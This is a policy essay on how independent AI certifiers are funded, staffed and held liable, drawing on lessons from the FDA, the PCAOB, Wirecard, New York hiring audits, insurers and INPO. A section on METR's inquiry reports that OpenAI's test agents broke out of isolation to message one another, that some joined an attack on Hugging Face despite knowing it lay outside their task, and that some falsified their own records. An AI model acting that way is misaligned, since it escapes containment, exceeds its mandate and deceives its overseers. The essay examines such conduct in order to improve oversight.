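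More certifiers would also help by cutting the six months without weakening the tests. But the EU could not quickly replace the notified bodies it lost, and engineers for an AI certifier would be at least as hard to find, because the companies they inspect also want to hire them.

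## What happens when oversight is short of money and staff?

An overseer can get its money from an annual legislative appropriation, a compulsory levy on an industry, a fee for each inspection, or donations. Whoever can cut off that money gains some influence over the overseer, often without having to cut it off.

| Source of money | How stable it is | Who gains leverage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
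| Annual appropriation | Can shrink with any budget | Legislators and the ministers who draft the budget | The US government's AI testing centre |
| Compulsory levy | Steady while the law stands | Whoever approves the amount | The PCAOB |
| Fee per service | Rises and falls with demand | The customer, if it can go elsewhere | EU notified bodies |
| Donations | Lasts as long as the grant | The donors | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI |

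The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs would be a levy. In theory, a levy is the safest of the four, because no single company can withhold its share and no legislature has to vote on it every year. But two accounting watchdogs funded by levies ran into trouble, one because it was tiny and the other because politicians turned against it.

### What drug companies' fees bought

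In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers and often took more than two years to review a new drug. Drug companies and people with AIDS protested at the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying for reviews and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. It now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. The fee for a full application is more than $4 million, though most of the fee income comes from annual charges on drugs already approved. Together the fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs.

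The FDA earns the fee whether or not it approves the drug, and a company cannot take its drug to a rival agency, so it cannot make the threat that Larkfield could make to its certifier. But the industry as a whole still has leverage, because the fee law expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates fees and deadlines with the industry, and Congress then votes on the result. If the law lapsed, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

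GAO found in its 2002 report on the fees that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.1 to 3.5 per cent. With roughly 30 approvals a year, that is about one extra withdrawal every eight years, which could easily be chance. However, GAO's count does not include the painkiller Vioxx, which was approved in 1999 and left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

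The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it is probably because reviewers who are short of time settle their remaining doubts in the drug's favour. Rejecting a drug also meets the deadline, but the FDA then has to defend its decision to the company.

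Even so, the fees probably did more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs saved at least 140,000 years of life, while patients lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that were later withdrawn. The second figure leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the true margin could be smaller.

It is less clear that the money had to come from industry. In an earlier paper in *Health Affairs*, Carpenter and other colleagues found that reviews sped up as the FDA hired more staff, regardless of who paid for the staff. Congress could therefore have achieved much of the same speed with taxpayers' money, if it had been willing to spend it. The fees also skewed the agency's work. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring drugs after approval, even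 though good monitoring makes faster review safer.

An AI law could copy the parts of the FDA's fee system that worked, but it would need to handle deadlines more carefully. Larkfield would pay the same fee whether its chatbot passed or failed, and couldn't take it to another certifier. If a proper test takes four months and the certifier has promised an answer in three, the law should let the certifier extend the deadline and publish its reasons.

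### Germany's accounting panel and Wirecard

From 2005, Germany left the first check of listed companies' accounts to a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel. Business and professional associations ran it, and listed companies paid for it through a compulsory levy. The panel relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. If a company refused, or serious doubts remained, the state financial regulator, BaFin, could step in and use legal powers.

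In February 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported suspicious accounting at the payments company Wirecard, BaFin asked the panel to investigate. The panel had a budget of about €6 million a year and about 15 employees to cover every listed company in the country. According to press reports, it assigned one of them to Wirecard. The panel had still not finished its investigation 16 months later, when Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

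The levy had given the panel a steady but insufficient income. More staff might not have been enough either, because the panel's job was to check whether accounts followed the rules, and it had no power to search offices or demand records from banks. Wirecard's auditor, Ernst & Young, had also failed to detect the missing cash for years.

BaFin had far more staff and stronger powers, and it did no better. In 2019 it banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists. A 2020 review by the European Union's securities regulator criticised both bodies. Germany nevertheless ended the panel's contract and gave all its work to BaFin from January 2022. A private body with 15 employees was much easier to abolish than a ministry's own regulator, so the takeover is weak evidence that the state was the better overseer.

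### The PCAOB's levy and its politics

The PCAOB had the resources that the German panel lacked. Its 2025 budget was $399.7 million, and it ended the year with 864 staff. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* describes the board's main source of money as an annual fee on listed companies and brokers. The audit firms it inspects do not pay this fee, so they cannot punish a harsh inspection by withholding money.

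Politicians can still threaten the PCAOB. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that on 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC within a year. Its supporters had put it in a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The PCAOB survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided on 19 June that the provision did not belong in that type of bill. The provision would then have needed 60 votes, which Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025) called almost certainly unworkable.

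The SEC had an easier way to shrink the PCAOB, whose budget takes effect only with the SEC's approval. In July 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said he expected the commission to look at board members' pay. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the board voted in December to cut its 2026 budget to $362.1 million, the fee to $306 million and its staff to 817. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent and other members' by 42 per cent. The SEC approved the budget in January, according to CFO Dive.

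The cuts have continued. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board also plans to focus its enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That could save money, but the board would also act later, because a bad audit causes damage only when the company's troubles become public.

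The PCAOB is not starved of money. Christina Ho, a departing board member, pointed out that its budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and that it had underspent by an average of more than 7 per cent a year since 2018. She thought the cut for 2026 should have been deeper. Even a budget of $350 million would be larger than the one for 2022, before adjusting for inflation. The PCAOB's acting chair insisted that it could still do its job.

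The levy did not make the PCAOB independent of the SEC. The commission approves the board's budget and can replace its members, and it did both in 2026. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that members have been replaced under new administrations before. An AI levy would be better protected if the law set the rate, or a formula for it, and required the supervisor to publish its reasons for cutting the budget, but a majority in Congress could still abolish the levy.

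### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required private audits of AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for racial and sex bias. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The law does not forbid biased software. Its drafters expected publicity to discourage its use, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results and employers would want to publish good ones.

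In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

Those figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have sent notices by email. The law also applies only if the software replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. So two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues therefore call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law.

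Employers have good reasons to interpret the law narrowly. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit that revealed bias could help applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more. The published audits are therefore likely to be flattering. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the figures were above the level below which discrimination is usually suspected.

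That level is known as the four-fifths rule. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants get through, the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, which just passes. But if another 20 applicants who had not given their sex were rejected, and all of them were women, the women's rate would be 40 in 120 and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often hide a failure of this kind. Collecting the audits took them hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central list and some employers put each new report at the same web address as the old one. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

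The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had not received many complaints.

Complaints may not have been reaching the department. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Few applicants would have had reason to call anyway, because a person who gets a rejection email cannot tell that a program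 rejected them or that the employer should have had the program audited.

The comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's reviews of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

Lack of money explains only part of this. The department had a workbook for judging violations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither when it reviewed the audits. It has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Under a new mayor and commissioner, it has also become more aggressive toward businesses in general, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Enforcement may improve, but staff cannot easily enforce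 a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them. If every large employer had to declare on a public register whether it used such software and, if it claimed to be exempt, why, inspectors would at least have declarations to check.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Evaluators of the most advanced AI need skilled people and expensive computing power, and the cheapest source of that computing power may be the company they are examining.

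In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

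METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 for six days of work. The three people doing the work needed this access to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words long.

The access was unusually good in some ways. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had two days and about 285 records. When they objected that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 records, some of which they already had. They then checked the material more carefully than most outside inspectors do, tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant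 activity on the main message board, but that, because many records had gaps, they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity itself.

They could not test the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its own infrastructure was still under attack after that. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July, when nearly all of the records that METR read begin.) The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and all seven concerned the models or the test. The investigators did not examine the questions whose honest answers might have embarrassed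 OpenAI most: whether its safeguards were adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether its planned remedies would work.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. METR had two protections against abuse of this power. It could describe the terms of the inquiry even if OpenAI objected, and the first page includes a statement by METR on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report disclosing it. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. One marked deletion concerns how the main model was trained and used.

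METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The inspectors in Gujarat faced a similar problem because they were worried about losing a fee. METR was worried about losing access, so funding from another source would not solve its problem.

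The free computing created another problem. To read the records, METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. A rival company's model might have been safer, if OpenAI had agreed to let it read the records.

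Nothing in the report suggests that the credits softened its findings. It describes agents that knew the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, and others that worked out how to falsify their own records. The weakness is that OpenAI could decide whether an inquiry took place. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared, wanted a neutral body to have the access that federal investigators have after a plane crash, guaranteed by law if necessary. Such a body would need its own computing budget. At METR's rate, ten inquiries a year would use $4 million of computing, in addition to salaries.

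### Are there enough auditors?

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) connects METR's credits with SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026. The bill requires a state agency to certify IVOs by January 2028. The organisations that could apply are mostly young, and many depend on grants. METR's largest publicly announced grant, in 2024, was about $17 million. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing but does not carry out audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026.

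The federal government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, about a fortieth of the PCAOB's budget the following year. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. But the companies take part by agreement. CAISI also takes direction from the commerce secretary and renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the secretary's instructions. It is open to political pressure in much the same way as the PCAOB but, unlike the PCAOB, isn't funded by a levy.

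Whether there are enough auditors depends on how deep an audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out AVERI's approach, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to what outside evaluators do now. Higher levels need more time and more access to confidential company information. The fourth requires continuous checking, strict enough to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and might support an international treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as an early goal for the leading companies. METR's inquiry went deeper into the records than a typical first-level audit, but it was short and covered only what OpenAI had agreed to.

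A rough calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose ten developers each need a yearly audit, and each audit takes ten specialists three months. That comes to

10 × 10 × ¼ = 25 person-years

which the existing organisations could perhaps manage between them. If each developer instead releases six important models a year and every one needs its own audit, the total is 150 person-years. Continuous checking would take more still. All these figures are invented, but they suggest that the field could staff an annual audit of a few large companies well before it could staff a check on every release.

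The specialists are also hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Those are the people AI companies most want to hire. An auditor would also have to turn away anyone who recently worked for the company being audited or owns its shares, which could exclude many of the best candidates in such a small field. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, so a state agency would struggle to judge whether an applicant is qualified.

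In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove confidential material but not findings it disliked. Evaluators would not have to learn a company's systems afresh each time. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short and colleagues found that returning auditors report fewer violations, which gives her worry some support. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it requires more of them.

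AI could do part of the work, as it did for METR, and will probably do more as it improves. METR judged that it could not have done its inquiry in the time available without AI. People still had to check the results, and they found this hard because the AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages.

The EU's notified-body backlog shows what can happen when a law requires more inspections than inspectors can carry out. A state in that position can delay the deadline, accept weaker auditors or require less of each audit. The public can at least see a delay, but Larkfield's certificate would look the same as before if the auditors were weaker or the audits less demanding.

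## Would liability or compulsory insurance make certifiers stricter?

Larkfield's certifier loses money for passing a dangerous chatbot only if somebody discovers the mistake and punishes it. An insurer covering the harm would lose money whenever injured patients won their claims, even if no supervisor had noticed a problem. In the July 2026 AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, therefore proposes that insurers do the job that recent AI bills give to IVOs.

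Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories as a success. Weil replies that the lab earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks this still works because a toaster is most likely to burn the people who buy it. An AI model could attack a company that never bought it, so customers have less reason to demand strict tests.

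### How the mandate would work

Under Weil's plan, developers of the most advanced AI would have to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom the developer harms. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough capital. The insurers would judge how safe the AI was. They could hire the engineers an IVO would have hired, or pay an outside firm to test the models. That firm would want to please the insurer, which would want an accurate answer.

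Each policy would last a year and cover everything the developer does, so routine model updates would not need a new policy. A big change, such as training a new frontier model or letting anyone download one, would trigger a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open. The insurer could also make cover conditional on fixing safety problems.

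The developer would still choose its insurer and pay it. Weil responds that an insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. This depends on people being able to sue the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a law shielded developers from lawsuits, as Ball's proposal partly would, insurers would have fewer claims to pay and less reason to inspect.

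Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect. For example, if insured companies' carelessness causes ten extra accidents a year and their insurers' inspections prevent eight, the public still suffers two more accidents a year than it would without insurance.

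Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers can do better than this, especially with catastrophic risks. But he cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who found cases where insurers charged too little to win business, or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

### Boiler inspections

According to *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015), boilers and other machinery were the first things insurers regularly inspected. Boilers were well suited to inspection because an engineer could look for corrosion or a faulty valve, and the insurer could refuse to cover an owner who would not repair it. States and engineering societies also wrote boiler codes, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for safer boilers.

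The usual boiler policy pays for the owner's broken equipment and lost income, but not for a tenant's injuries in an explosion. Preventing explosions protects both owners and tenants, but an insurer that pays only for the owner's losses has no financial reason to spend more on prevention than those losses justify. Weil's mandate would avoid this problem by requiring coverage for harm to other people.

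### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

American nuclear power is a closer precedent for advanced AI, because it has few companies and its worst accidents are rare. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect and rate each plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) says that INPO also monitors plants' data between visits and records serious gaps as areas for improvement.

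In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees explains that nuclear companies agreed to oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because one company's accident could ruin the rest. He calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The companies also had a financial reason to watch one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator may have to help pay for a major accident at any plant. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's ratings also affect its members' insurance terms.

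Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives, who learn how one another's plants scored. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits their involvement, along with harsh but private reviews, more than fines or public embarrassment. US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably better run, but running time is an indirect measure of safety. Regulation, technology and ownership also changed over the same period, and no similar group of plants existed outside INPO for comparison.

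Peer pressure sometimes failed. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it took a regulator with the power to close the plant to force a change. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

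The two bodies still work closely together. They jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the country submitted under an international nuclear safety agreement.

INPO keeps its ratings secret so that plant staff will speak frankly about mistakes. This probably makes the inspections better, but people who live near a plant can't find out how it was rated. They have to rely on the NRC's public inspections, or trust that INPO is being strict.

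AI companies have some of the same reasons to watch one another, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to strengthen those reasons by making every leading developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research.

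A single mutual would stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer. But most electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, while AI companies compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their newest models. Its members might also prefer lax rules, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model of self-regulation, unless a regulator like the NRC could step in.

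### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think AI insurance will be more like cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking. For years, companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little idea how often they happened or what they cost. A surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

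Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They mostly relied on questionnaires, partly because customers disliked closer inspection and could go to a competitor. Many set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use that information in court against the customer. This made it harder to learn which safeguards worked.

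Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI altogether. State commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The size of AI losses is hard to predict. False statements by a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once, and an insurer cannot spread its risk across customers who all depend on the same model.

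Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of losses, and reactors before any had melted down. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests making insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as the federal government already does for terrorist attacks. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues that insurers have good reasons to reduce risk, because safer customers cost less to insure and lower premiums attract more of them. He gives the example of car insurers, which use safety training and devices that monitor driving.

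Car insurers can learn from a great many crashes, but AI insurers have far fewer accidents to learn from. Pricing AI risk is also easier than reducing it. An insurer that charged every developer the same very high premium might stay in business for years without giving any of them a reason to improve. To reduce risk, it would have to identify the careful developers and charge them less. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders have no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones.

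CSIS therefore recommends licensing IVOs to supply insurers with that information. Insurers could then be customers of the certifiers as well as an alternative to them. Car insurers already do something similar by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars.

### What a capped policy leaves out

An insurer's potential loss ends at the limit of its policy. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to CSIS. Suppose a developer has a policy with that limit and faces two dangers:

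- **An ordinary accident.** It has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would do $100 million of harm.
- **A catastrophe.** It has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of harm.

The average yearly harm is $10 million from accidents and $100 million from catastrophes. The insurer pays for all the harm in an accident, but only $300 million in a catastrophe, which costs it an average of

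0.001 × $300 million = $0.3 million a year

Now suppose the developer could halve either danger by taking a precaution.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Average harm prevented per year | Insurer's average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of an accident | $2m | $5m | $5m |
| Halves the chance of a catastrophe | $10m | $50m | $0.15m |

Both precautions are worth taking, but the insurer has a financial reason to require only the first. The second would save the insurer more than it costs only if the policy limit exceeded $20 billion, nearly 70 times the limit in the example.

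The developer may have more to lose than its insurer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. If a developer with $50 billion at stake halved the risk of catastrophe, it would avoid an average loss of about $25 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend the $10 million even without insurance. The developer might still underestimate the danger, and Trout thinks overconfidence is common among AI founders, but an insurer with only $300 million at stake would have little reason to correct it. Compulsory insurance would do more to discipline a small developer that could not pay for even an ordinary accident.

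Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would barely affect premiums. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the dangers that insurance cannot cover. He also wants courts to award extra damages after near misses, so that a developer would pay for risking a catastrophe even if it did not happen.

Weil also argues that precautions against insured accidents help prevent catastrophes. This seems right for containment, which failed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger may lead to no ordinary insurance claims before a disaster.

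Money from the government or investors would help pay victims, but would not necessarily make anyone stricter. CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Taxpayers would then bear losses that an insurer might otherwise have tried to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Those investors would want safer developers, but would have the same trouble identifying them as insurers do.

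### Should people be able to sue the certifier?

A law could also put the certifier's money at risk by letting injured people sue it for a careless inspection. American courts already allow this in many cases. Someone who inspects a product or workplace to protect other people generally has to take reasonable care, even if they volunteered. In 1990 Alabama's supreme court applied this principle to a trade association that had set standards for diving boards. People have also successfully sued Underwriters Laboratories.

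Logue's researchers found 171 reported cases of alleged careless inspection by insurers. Of these, 107 involved workplace injury insurance and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers. Insurers lost about as many of the boiler cases as they won. Outcomes depended largely on whether the victim or the insured company had relied on the inspection. Some courts also let insurers disclaim liability in the policy, while others refused, so the risk was hard to predict. European certifiers face similar uncertainty because courts disagreed about who could claim against TÜV Rheinland over PIP's breast implants.

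Supporters of immunity argue that this uncertainty discourages useful inspections, because an insurer can avoid liability for a bad factory visit by never visiting. Officials at several large insurers told Logue that they hold back safety advice for this reason, although he could not check this against their records. Liability also raises premiums, which may leave some companies without insurance. Some states have responded with "Good Samaritan" laws that protect insurers from these lawsuits.

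Immunity is easier to defend for insurers than for IVOs. An insurer with immunity still pays claims under its policy when it misses a danger, so it has some reason to inspect carefully. An IVO with immunity would pay nothing and would risk only its licence and reputation. The FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, has an immunity clause, so Congress may soon have to decide how much protection certifiers need.

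A limit on damages could be a compromise. Suppose Larkfield's certifier earns a fee of $2 million. A careful inspection costs it $1.2 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit over a mistake. A careless one costs $0.8 million and leaves a 5 per cent chance. If the harm comes to $100 million, the certifier's average profit is:

| Damages the certifier must pay | Careful inspection | Careless inspection |
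|---|---|---|
| The full $100m | −$0.2m | −$3.8m |
| Up to $20m | $0.6m | $0.2m |
| None (immunity) | $0.8m | $1.2m |

Full liability drives even the careful certifier out of business unless it can raise its fee, and immunity makes carelessness more profitable than care. With damages capped at $20 million, the certifier can stay in business and earns more by being careful. As with fines, though, a certifier cannot pay more than it owns, so the law would need to require it to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the damages.

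The example also depends on courts being able to tell a careful inspection from a careless one. A jury could understand that the certifier tested 200 emergencies when it had promised 5,000. It would struggle more to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was good enough, and might check instead whether the certifier had completed the usual forms. Certifiers would then have a reason to spend more time on forms and less on unusual tests, especially if a record of an unexplained danger could later help somebody sue them.

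## Do the AI laws and bills of 2026 avoid the known failures?

California and Illinois let an AI company choose the organisation that checks it, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would do the same. California's law and parts of the federal bill forbid the company to make payment depend on what the checker finds, but the company can still hire a different checker the next year, a threat Larkfield's certifier also faced.

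The table compares these schemes with the EU's AI Act of 2024. The FRONTIER Act column covers the bill's rules for the largest developers, as introduced in July 2026.

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each IVO proposes its own methods | The state lists topics; the developer writes the safety framework | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; the IVO proposes methods and a federal official approves them | EU law; standards bodies write the details |
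| Who selects the certifier | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Often nobody, because the company checks itself; otherwise the company |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, under rules still to come | The company |
| Who checks the certifier | A state agency, which can end its designation | State officials can read its reports | A federal official, who can order repeat assessments and revoke licences | National authorities |
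| Who is liable for errors | Left to general law; an audit counts as evidence | Not addressed in the audit terms | IVO immune except for some wilful misconduct | Left largely to national law; notified bodies need insurance |

### California approves auditors but requires no audits

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status. It sets no deadline for approving the first IVO. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

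The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, under which a seven-member state commission would have written two kinds of standard, one for meeting the law and a stricter one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, banking, transport and every other field, and said established standards bodies were better suited to the work. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the amendments of 24 August that removed the commission, though it still called a state framework for IVOs premature. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, approved the final one by 37 to 0.

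The chamber had a point about expertise, but under the bill only the commission would have defined what a safe system must achieve. Without it, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and the agency judges whether the IVO is competent to use them. One IVO could test Larkfield's chatbot on 200 emergencies and another on 5,000, and both could hold the same state designation. The bill therefore omits the first step of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, in which government sets the outcome. Relying on the standards bodies the chamber prefers would bring back the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe.

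The law also lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses. A market rate can be too low to pay for a proper audit, as it was in Gujarat. An IVO must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on the systems it failed. Larkfield could therefore take a bad chatbot to five IVOs and publish the one favourable result. The agency could fix both problems when it writes the criteria, by setting a minimum amount of testing and requiring IVOs to disclose which systems they failed.

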